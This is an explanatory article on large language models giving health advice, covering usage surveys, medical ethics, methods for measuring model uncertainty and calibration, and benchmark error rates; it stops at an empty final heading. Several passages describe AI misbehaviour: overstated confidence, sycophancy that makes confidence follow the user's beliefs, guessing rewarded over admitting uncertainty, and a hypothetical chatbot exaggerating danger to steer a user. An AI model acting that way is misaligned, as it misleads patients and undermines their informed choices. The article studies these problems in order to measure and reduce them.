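# Uncertainty, Bias and Manipulation When Language Models Give Health Advice

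## Language models as a source of health advice

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have asked chatbots questions they once took to a doctor, a pharmacist or a search engine, such as what a rash might be, whether two drugs are safe to take together, or what a blood test means. Doctors and hospitals also use LLMs to look up guidelines, write notes and draft replies to patients. Much of the ethical debate concerns answers that sound more certain than they should, advice that repeats the inequities in health data, and conversations that steer patients in ways they would reject if they understood them.

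### How a model produces an answer

Training starts with text from books, websites, journal articles and forum posts. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers that computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for every token that could come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers to give that token a slightly higher probability. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It also learns a good deal of medicine in the process, because a network that has captured some pharmacology is better at predicting the next word of a pharmacology textbook.

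At this stage the model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers add post-training. People write sample answers and rate the model's attempts, and the developer adjusts the network towards answers that raters score highly. For health questions, some of the raters are doctors. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 260 physicians had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years.

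When someone types a question, the model computes probabilities for the first token of the answer. The software draws one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. For a question $q$ and an answer made of tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$ the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(w_1, w_2, \dots \mid q) = P(w_1 \mid q) \times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \times \cdots$$

so every token depends on the ones before it. Suppose an answer has reached the words "Your tiredness is probably due to low", and the model gives 55% to "iron", 20% to "thyroid" and the rest to other continuations (the numbers are invented). The software draws "iron". The sentences that follow then fit iron: foods, supplements, a repeat test. The reader gets a page about iron and sees nothing of the 45% that lay elsewhere. Many current models generate a stretch of working text before the answer, which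 helps with hard questions, but they produce that text in the same way.

Many products add retrieval, in which the software looks up web pages, guidelines or the user's own records and adds them to the text the model works from. This helps because medical guidance keeps changing after a model's training ends. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that, without newer documents, a system presents outdated recommendations as confidently as settled knowledge. Retrieval only partly solves this problem, because the search may return a poor source and the model may fail to recognise it as poor.

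When an LLM samples tokens, no step checks the finished sentence against the facts. A person's fluency in medical language is decent evidence of medical training, because few people acquire it any other way. An LLM's fluency is very little evidence that its advice is sound. Many of its fluent answers are correct, but a sentence with the wrong dose is as grammatical and assured as one with the right dose. Researchers call a fluent statement that is false or has no source a hallucination.

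### Who checks the answer

In the simplest case, a member of the public asks a general chatbot and no professional sees the exchange. Only the person who asked can check the answer, and they may not know enough to do so. In a poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice.

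A doctor may also become involved too late. DeVerna and colleagues retell the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet, consulted ChatGPT, and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors treated him for days before learning that he had consulted the chatbot. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never established exactly what advice he had received.

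Dedicated health products can draw on the user's own data. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a waitlist on 7 January 2026 as a separate space inside ChatGPT, where users could link Apple Health and other apps and, in the United States, their medical records. Many people already entered such information by hand: 41% of the AI health users in KFF's poll had put test results, doctors' notes or similar information into a chatbot. OpenAI described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". On 23 July it began opening a revised version to all US users aged 18 and over, including those on the free plan. The main change is that ChatGPT can now, with permission, use connected health information in any conversation, for instance to allow for a recent injury when someone plans a weekend walk. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company made this change because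 early users held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated space.

OpenAI has physicians write test scenarios and scoring guides for these models, and physicians tried the product before release. But nobody reviews an individual answer before the user reads it. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes and encourages people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their provider. Outside researchers soon ran their own safety test on ChatGPT Health. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) notes that consumer health apps fall outside HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

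Clinician tools put a licensed professional between the model and the patient. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes Margie Albers, a family physician in Miles City, Montana, who uses one program to draft visit notes and another, OpenEvidence, to check diagnoses and guidelines against cited sources. Companies also sell versions to whole organisations, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (November 2026) announces agents for the product that operate other healthcare software.

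Physicians have adopted AI quickly. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* cites an American Medical Association finding that more than four in five US physicians used AI for at least one purpose in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. These figures include a lot of use for paperwork. In the association's 2024 survey, 66% of physicians used AI for at least one purpose, but 21% of physicians used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes and only 12% for help with a diagnosis.

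Drafted messages differ from the other clinical use because the model's words go to the patient. When a patient writes through the clinic's online portal, an LLM drafts a reply from the message and the medical record, and a clinician is supposed to read, correct and send it. The patient receives the reply under the clinician's name and may not know that a program wrote the first version. Catching errors depends on how closely the clinician reads the draft, but clinics adopt these tools to save clinicians time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is therefore a worry in both clinical uses. Still, clinical tools enter a system with licensing, malpractice liability, device regulation and institutional review. DeVerna and colleagues call that oversight imperfect, but consumer chatbots fall outside it entirely.

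### How many people ask, and why

OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, up from 230 million in January. Both counts are broad, and the January one explicitly included "wellness". Also in January, OpenAI reported a narrower count of healthcare questions, which one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asked each week and over 40 million people asked each day. Outsiders cannot check these figures because only the company sees the conversations.

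Independent surveys in the United States agree closely on how many people use AI for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026, in which 34% said they ever used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. KFF's poll of February and March found that 32% had used AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year. In KFF's May poll (KFF, 2026), 29% reported using it for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. OpenAI's own survey produced a much higher figure, three in five adults within three months. The independent polls are the better guide, but they may still miss some exposure, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results and people read those without thinking of themselves as chatbot users.

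The Pew respondents gave these reasons:

| Reason for using a chatbot | Share of US adults |
| --- | --- |
| To get health information quickly | 28% |
| To figure out what is causing symptoms | 25% |
| To get information at little or no cost | 22% |
| To learn about treatments | 22% |
| To learn more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22% |
| To help understand lab results | 20% |
| To ask about something uncomfortable to discuss | 18% |
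| To help decide whether to go to a doctor | 15% |

A quarter of adults, then, use chatbots for something close to diagnosis, whatever the products' stated purpose.

Poor access to care partly explains why people ask chatbots about health, but its role is easy to overstate. In the Pew survey, 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, and 44% of people under 30 did so, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. The typical user has access to care. Still, KFF found that 19% of people who use AI for health named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% named having no regular provider or no appointment. Cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000, and having no provider or appointment was one for 38% of users under 30. People who turn to AI for these reasons have the fewest chances to get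 a second opinion on the chatbot's advice. They may also be slightly more likely to believe it. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care.

A patient can ask a chatbot to put a specialist's letter into ordinary language, and then to explain it again more simply, at any hour and without embarrassment. A chatbot can also help someone who sees a test result before the doctor has discussed it, which 28% of KFF's users gave as a major reason for asking. In the Pew survey, 47% of health users called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% of little or no help. The help also reaches people who did not ask the question themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*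 reports OpenAI's estimate that Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week in October 2026 about healthcare for someone else.

One such case appears in OpenAI's January report. Ayrin Santoso, in San Francisco, told ChatGPT that her mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost vision, which the family had put down to fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a hypertensive crisis and possible stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, which confirmed the fear, and went to hospital. She has since recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. OpenAI chose this story, just as critics choose the bromide case, and neither example shows how often such outcomes occur.

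Some of the broader evidence for benefit is weaker than it appears. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm, but more than 60% would fall outside those hours if questions were spread evenly around the clock. *Generative AI/LLMs for Plain Language Medical Information* (Pal, Wangmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies from January 2023 to July 2024 and found the answers reasonably accurate and sufficiently readable, with lower accuracy on complex questions. Only three of the studies involved patients, and the models tested are now several generations old. User satisfaction is also inconclusive. In an earlier Pew survey, published in April 2026, nearly half found chatbots very convenient for health information, but only 18% rated them extremely or very accurate, Healthcare Dive reported.

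### The ethical principles at stake

Medicine already has principles for judging advice. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, and medical schools now teach them widely. Respect for autonomy means letting people who are capable of deciding make their own choices, and giving them what they need to do so. Beneficence means acting for the patient's good, and non-maleficence means not causing harm. Justice requires a fair distribution of benefits, burdens and risks. No principle automatically outranks the others, and they can conflict. A chatbot that answered every question with "see a doctor" would avoid some harm, but it would also withhold most of the benefits described above, and people without a doctor would lose the most.

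Informed consent is the most familiar way medicine puts autonomy into practice. Before a treatment, the clinician explains what it involves, its expected benefits, its risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing. The patient must be able to decide, must understand the explanation, and must agree without deception or coercion. A signature records this process but cannot replace it. People also use chatbots' answers to decide whether to go to hospital, stop a drug or accept an operation. Asking a chatbot a question is not consent to treatment, but a decision that rests on a misleading answer is badly informed even if the consent forms are properly completed.

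Hidden uncertainty is the risk that an answer sounds more certain than the knowledge behind it justifies. It threatens non-maleficence, because people may act on a wrong answer without checking it, and autonomy, because they cannot consider doubts that the answer leaves out.

The risk of inequitable advice is that a model serves some groups worse than others because its training data reflect unequal care. This is primarily a problem of justice, though worse advice may also harm the people who receive it.

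Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving or pressuring people, or by bypassing their judgement, though accounts differ on exactly what counts. It threatens autonomy even when the result is good for the patient. For example, a chatbot might exaggerate a danger to get a reluctant user to attend a screening appointment. The appointment may well save the user's life, but the user did not get to decide based on the facts.

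## How uncertainty in a medical answer arises and is measured

Before a chatbot can show people how uncertain its advice is, its developers need a way to measure that uncertainty. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, but most work under some conditions and fail badly under others, partly because an answer can be uncertain for two different reasons.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous cases

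Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know. Suppose someone asks whether a drug that reached the market last month is safe to take with warfarin, a blood thinner. The manufacturer's label has the answer, but the model's training ended before the label existed. Retrieving the label or training the model on it would supply the missing information.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself. On the first day of a fever, flu, a cold and early pneumonia can look alike, and more medical knowledge will not distinguish them. A vague question also creates aleatoric uncertainty. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" The safe answer is different for a healthy 25-year-old and for someone with kidney disease, and the question doesn't show who is asking.

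Aleatoric uncertainty, which researchers often call irreducible, is irreducible only while the available information stays fixed. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) describes a patient who has been tired for two months. Iron deficiency looks likely, but more blood tests may reveal coeliac disease, an autoimmune condition that impairs iron absorption. Even a model that had learned everything written about coeliac disease could not detect it from two months of tiredness alone. Given only the patient's message, the uncertainty is aleatoric, but the clinic may be able to reduce it by ordering more tests.

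Distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is useful mainly because the remedies differ. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) recommend retrieval or further training for the first and abstention for the second. But abstention alone does little for a patient, and a good doctor with an ambiguous case asks another question or orders a test.

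### Splitting the total into two parts

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to diagnosis $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Complete certainty has an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two diagnoses has 1 bit, and an even split among four has 2.

To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, researchers compare the predictions of several models. For $M$ models with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average prediction $\bar p$,

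$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction. The sum on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which estimates the aleatoric part. The remainder $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the models disagree and estimates the epistemic part. The reasoning is that a case is probably ambiguous if every competent model is uncertain about it, but if the models are confident in different answers, at least one of them lacks some knowledge.

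If two equally weighted models each assign 50% to flu and 50% to pneumonia, their average is also 50/50 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so disagreement contributes nothing and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model instead gives flu 100% and the other gives pneumonia 100%, the average and the total are unchanged, but each model's own entropy is zero, so the whole bit is epistemic. Most real cases are mixed. If one model gives 90/10 and the other 10/90, the total of 1 bit splits into 0.47 aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic.

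This method depends on which models are used. Models that learned from much the same text tend to make the same mistakes, and if all of them assign 100% probability to the same wrong diagnosis, every term in the equation is zero. Running several models also costs more and takes longer, which is why Liu and colleagues consider the method impractical for live medical chat. Most methods used in practice rely on a single model and estimate only total uncertainty.

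### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The measure of uncertainty that needs the least extra computation is the set of token probabilities, which the model computes anyway. In a multiple-choice test, researchers read off the probability that the next token is A, B, C or D. For a free-text answer they can multiply the probabilities of all its tokens, but this penalises long answers, so they usually take some kind of average.

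Averaging token probabilities can overstate a model's confidence in a long medical term. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, show a model wrongly diagnosing "anticholinergic toxicity", which the software splits into five tokens. The model gave the first token, "Ant", a low probability, but the rest of the term was highly predictable after it, so the wrong diagnosis had an average confidence of 0.754. In a hypothetical case where the first token has a probability of 0.2 and the next four have 0.95 each, the average is 0.80, while the product is only 0.16. The high average doesn't reflect the model's doubt about which diagnosis to choose, because the last four tokens only complete the spelling of the term.

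Some of what looks like a model's confidence in a medical answer is a preference for certain answer letters. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (November 2026), Mariya tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and the Arabic-centred Jais-adapted-7B. Jais picked option C for 60% of the Arabic questions, though it was correct for only 24%. Jais often answered with the Arabic spelling of a letter, so Mariya counted Arabic and Latin letters together. Counting Latin letters alone changed the chosen option for 35% of the questions but barely affected accuracy.

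The alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, even if its developer does not release token probabilities. Apart from hedging phrases, it is also the only kind of confidence that users can see. But the number is itself generated text and may have little relation to the model's token probabilities. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on medical questions with the correct option removed. LLaMA-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97%, while its token probabilities gave the chosen option 28%, barely above the 25% expected from a random pick among four. For GPT-4o the two figures were much closer, at 86% and 88%.

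### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy treats disagreement among a model's own answers as a sign of uncertainty. The software asks the same question several times, with randomness switched on, and groups the answers by meaning, so that "low iron" and "iron deficiency" count as one answer. It then computes the entropy of the groups. Suppose that out of ten answers about tiredness, seven blame iron deficiency, two an underactive thyroid and one coeliac disease:

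$$0.7 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.7} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.2} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

Grouping answers by meaning works better than comparing their wording, because a model can phrase one diagnosis in many ways. When a model is guessing, its answers tend to vary, which raises the entropy. Some versions of this measure also weight each answer by its token probabilities.

The most serious weakness of semantic entropy is that it cannot detect an error the model repeats every time. All ten answers then fall into one group, and the entropy of one group is $1 \times \log_2 1 = 0$, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the training text repeated an outdated dose many times, the model may well give that dose in all ten answers. Training text often repeats old guidance and popular misconceptions, so semantic entropy can miss these errors even though it detects unstable guesses.

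Common diagnoses cause a similar problem. Ren and colleagues describe a patient who reports only non-specific symptoms such as fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia should come up about equally often, but the model answers "flu" nearly every time because flu is so common in its training data. Its measured confidence is therefore high, although the symptoms justify very little confidence.

Repeated sampling is also slow. Liu and colleagues timed several methods on the same hardware and found that semantic entropy took 10 to 26 seconds per question, compared with about one second for simple token probabilities.

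### Calibration error

Whichever signal researchers choose, they need to check it against the facts. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

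$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10$.

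A low ECE is surprisingly easy to get. In this example 130 of the 200 answers are right, so a model that said "65%" every time would have an ECE of zero, and its confidence would be useless for spotting errors. Researchers therefore report other measures too. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0; lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. For the same 200 answers:

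| Confidence stated for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 65% throughout | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |

Mariya found that token probabilities from Qwen and Jais were severely overconfident on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.242 and 0.486. Qwen gave its chosen option a probability above 99% on 69% of the English questions, but only 66% of those answers were right. Temperature scaling, which flattens all the probabilities by a single factor fitted on questions with known answers, removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. However, Jais's scaled confidence was close to chance level on nearly every question and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC at most 0.60). Both models did worse in Arabic, but the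 two sets of questions differ in subject and difficulty, so the gap cannot be attributed to language.

Larger models can do much better. Tahermazandarani and colleagues put 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams to five models and asked for a stated confidence with each answer. They also ran a version in which "insufficient information" replaced the correct option:

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE | Abstained once the right answer was gone |
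| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 0.193 | 36.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 0.171 | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.489 | 23.8% |

Prompt warnings that details might be missing hardly changed any model's confidence. Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat this as a failure, which seems too harsh. The warnings left the medical content of the questions the same and barely changed accuracy (GPT-5 scored 83.6% under the strongest one), so a well-calibrated model had little reason to lower its confidence.

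*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) is a broader, non-medical test that put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models, three times each. Some questions required spatial reasoning or arithmetic, some asked for the exact wording of well-known books, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among four options and honestly reporting 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Good calibration in a company's flagship model is therefore poor evidence that its cheaper models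 are well calibrated. The companies have since released newer models, and these scores may not apply to them.

Developers could fill this gap by publishing calibration results, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some.

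### How post-training can damage calibration

The first stage of training encourages calibration. If a word follows a phrase 70% of the time, the model minimises its error by giving that word a probability of 70%. Post-training instead rewards highly rated answers, and that reward does not keep the probability at 70%.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training, and that training on instructions and human ratings makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. One reason they give is that training on human ratings can increase sycophancy, so that a model's confidence follows the user's beliefs. Another is the chat format, because models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the same answer comes from the user.

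Scoring rules also affect whether a model admits uncertainty. Most benchmarks give zero marks for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, an observation that draws on work by Kalai and colleagues. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 marks on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so tuning a model to do well on these benchmarks trains it to guess. If a wrong answer lost one mark, the same guess would earn $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ marks on average, and abstaining would score better.

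Post-training does not always damage calibration. GPT-5 has been through extensive post-training and was still well calibrated on the exam questions above. Developers can train for calibration, but they have to measure it first.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%. For multiple-choice questions it works like this:

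1. Collect calibration questions with known answers, and record the probability that the model gave to each correct option.
2. Find the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach. Suppose it is 12%.
3. For a new question, keep every option with a probability of at least 12%. If the options have 55%, 28%, 13% and 4%, the set contains the first three.

The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated model, because the cut-off is based on the model's behaviour on the calibration questions. However, new questions must resemble the calibration questions (strictly, be exchangeable with them), so a cut-off set on exam questions carries no guarantee for messages from worried users.

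A weak model needs large answer sets to meet its coverage guarantee. In Mariya's study, coverage came within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. At 90% coverage, Qwen's sets held on average 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic, while Jais's held 86% and 89%. Picking 90% of the options at random would achieve the same coverage, so Jais's sets ruled out little more than random selection would. For two-thirds of the Arabic questions, Jais's set contained every option.

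The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so a patient with a surgical question can't rely on it for surgery specifically. With a 90% target, Qwen's sets contained the right answer for only 81% of English microbiology questions and 78% of Arabic surgery questions, though these subgroups were small. Sets with a single option, which a reader would take as the most reliable, were right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic. The basic method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which an ordinary health conversation does not have.

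### Abstaining and asking for more information

The simplest rule for abstention is to have a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold. How well this works depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When Mariya kept only the fifth of English questions on which Qwen was most confident, Qwen's error rate fell from 44% to 10%, but four out of five questions went unanswered. The same rule lowered Jais's error rate in Arabic from 69% to 54%.

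Another approach is to include abstention among the answer options. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from about 2,000 medical exam questions in four versions: with or without an option to abstain, and with or without the most important clue. They tested models from small open ones up to GPT-4.1 and measured uncertainty by the size of the conformal sets. Adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty far more than removing the clue did, though some of that increase may simply reflect the extra option the sets could include. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement, and the Qwen models abstained slightly less often in a reasoning mode.

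Human annotators then checked a small sample of answers from the Qwen models. They judged abstention appropriate in 38 of 49 cases with the clue removed, but the models had abstained in only 5 of those 38. The models had also abstained twice unnecessarily. The prompt probably contributed to the low rate of abstention. The models were told that one option was correct and asked to make their "best effort" to select it, which is close to an instruction not to abstain.

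Abstention rates alone can also mislead in the removed-answer test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, which removed the right answer from the list of options but kept all the clinical details. The accurate reply would have been "none of the above", which the models could not choose. GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" in only 19.2% of cases, half as often as GPT-4o, which makes it look less cautious. But it lowered its average confidence from 81% to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 18.6% of cases, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o, so it was clearly the safer model by that measure.

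In a conversation, the software can also ask for the missing detail. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite clear exam questions into vague ones, then trained a small classifier to distinguish the two using a model's internal activations before it answered. Across four open models, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to almost 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.45 to 0.62 on the same task, where 0.5 is chance. In one example, "I have a red itchy rash on my arm" got an ambiguity score of 0.82, and the system asked for details. When the user added that the rash had appeared after using a new scented lotion, the score fell to 0.39 and the model answered.

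Clarifying the flagged questions raised accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points. That is probably the best case, because the software replaced each vague question with the original clear one instead of asking a patient to clarify it. Real people may not know the missing detail or may leave out the part that matters. The classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style of vagueness rather than vagueness in general. It also needs access to the model's internal activations, so only the company that runs a commercial chatbot could add it.

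### Confidence as a consultation unfolds

Patients usually reveal their symptoms bit by bit, whereas exam questions provide all the information at once. Ren and colleagues tested 27 ways of measuring confidence on 583 cases from three medical datasets, revealing between 1% and 100% of each patient's information. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1 became steadily more accurate as they received more of the case. A good measure of confidence should have risen with accuracy, but no method was consistently reliable. For Llama-3.1, one token-based measure tracked accuracy almost perfectly on exam-style cases (a correlation of 0.98) but only loosely on synthetic patient dialogues (0.51).

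Simply asking GPT-4.1 to state its confidence as a number worked well by one measure. Its average confidence rose with the amount of information it had, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all three datasets. However, each correlation is based on only six levels of information, and stated confidence was poor at separating right from wrong diagnoses on the exam-style cases. Average confidence can rise with information even when the model judges individual patients badly.

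Ren and colleagues propose MedConf, a method for scoring confidence in a diagnosis. It retrieves medical text about the diagnosis, lists the expected symptoms, and marks each one as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has reported. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, "appendicitis" scores 30 out of 100 because too many of the decisive signs are still missing. MedConf outperformed existing methods in their tests. Unlike repeated sampling, it can lower confidence in a diagnosis that the model would give every time.

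Li and colleagues train the model itself to estimate whether the evidence is enough. For each case, they give it different combinations of history, examination, imaging and test results, and sample ten answers for each combination. The model then learns to predict the share of correct answers before it answers. They applied this method, called SuffiCE, to Kimi K2.6 and three Qwen models in October 2026.

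In one case, a two-day-old boy with green vomit and a swollen abdomen has Hirschsprung disease, a lack of nerve cells in the bowel. From the history alone, Qwen3.5-9B got the diagnosis right in 20% of attempts, yet its confidence before training was 0.96. When it was also given an X-ray that suggested an obstruction but didn't identify the cause, it was right in 40% of attempts and its confidence rose to 0.99. After training, its confidence stayed near 0.50 until a biopsy confirmed the diagnosis, then rose to 0.97. Confidence of 0.50 is still too high for a 20% chance of being right, but it would be low enough to prompt another test.

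On real emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases, SuffiCE training cut Kimi K2.6's Brier score from 0.219 to 0.105. Simply rescaling the untrained model's confidence lowered it to 0.124, so most of the gain did not require the new method. The training also improved the ranking of cases, which rescaling cannot do, raising AUROC from 0.69 to 0.84. The test included only 60 patients and four possible diagnoses.

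### Training models to express uncertainty faithfully

The confidence a model expresses can also differ from its internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate from how consistent its repeated answers are. A model is faithfully calibrated when the two match. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train models to attach a confidence score to every sentence. The training rewards scores that match this consistency, and gives extra weight to responses for which the model also correctly predicted how good the match would be. A second model then turns the scores into phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure".

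This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score across ten general datasets from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them. The two small models thus expressed their own uncertainty better than the much larger ones. It is still unclear whether the gain carries over to medical conversations.

Faithful wording, which matches a model's stated confidence to the consistency of its answers, would reveal uncertainty when those answers vary between samples. It would not reveal a consistent mistake, because a model that gives the same wrong dose in every sample would faithfully state that dose with full confidence.

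## How often medical answers are wrong, incomplete or overconfident

Most of the calibration results above come from exam questions with one right option. Medical advice usually combines several recommendations, and it can fail because one is dangerous or a necessary one is missing. Reported failure rates range from about 3% to more than 50%, depending on the cases, the system and, to a surprising extent, the format of the answer.

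### Potential harm in specialist consultations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which primary care doctors send questions to specialists, who advise from the written record without seeing the patient. The researchers chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered incidental details to keep patients anonymous. Specialists then added 1,000 cases by selecting ten variants of each original, with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history.

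To grade the answers, the researchers first had eight LLMs list things a doctor might plausibly do in each case, both good and bad. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions, and three physicians independently rated each one from 1 to 9. An answer should include actions rated 7 or higher and should not include those rated 3 or lower. Leaving out an action rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, counts as potentially severe harm only if all three physicians considered it severe. Grading software built on Gemini models compared each free-text answer with the list, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

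In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving her drugs to dampen the reaction and then going ahead with a slower infusion. Harmful recommendations like this one are called errors of commission, while failures to recommend something the patient needs are errors of omission.

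The latest version of the study, with tests from May and June 2026, focuses on 20 recent LLMs and four clinical products that use retrieval. If a doctor had followed the answers exactly, the best system would have created the potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Doing nothing is a weak comparison, however, because a doctor without AI would still examine the patient, start some treatment and wait for the specialist's reply.

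The four clinical products made the fewest errors, with no clear difference among them. Explicitly asking the general models for a complete answer improved their scores, but they still did worse than the clinical products. All the models did worse on the variants, even though the right advice had not changed. Having a second model review the answer reduced errors in some combinations, provided a strong model did the final review. Review by a different model worked better than self-review, by 2.6 percentage points on average.

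The percentages don't measure how often patients are injured. Primary care doctors had found these cases puzzling enough to consult a specialist, and few were urgent, so the results may not apply to simple questions or to emergencies. The grading software was also strict, and often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might reasonably leave to the patient's own doctor. Requiring unanimous ratings, however, lowers the percentages, because it excludes harms that only two of the three physicians considered severe.

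### Why omissions are hard to notice

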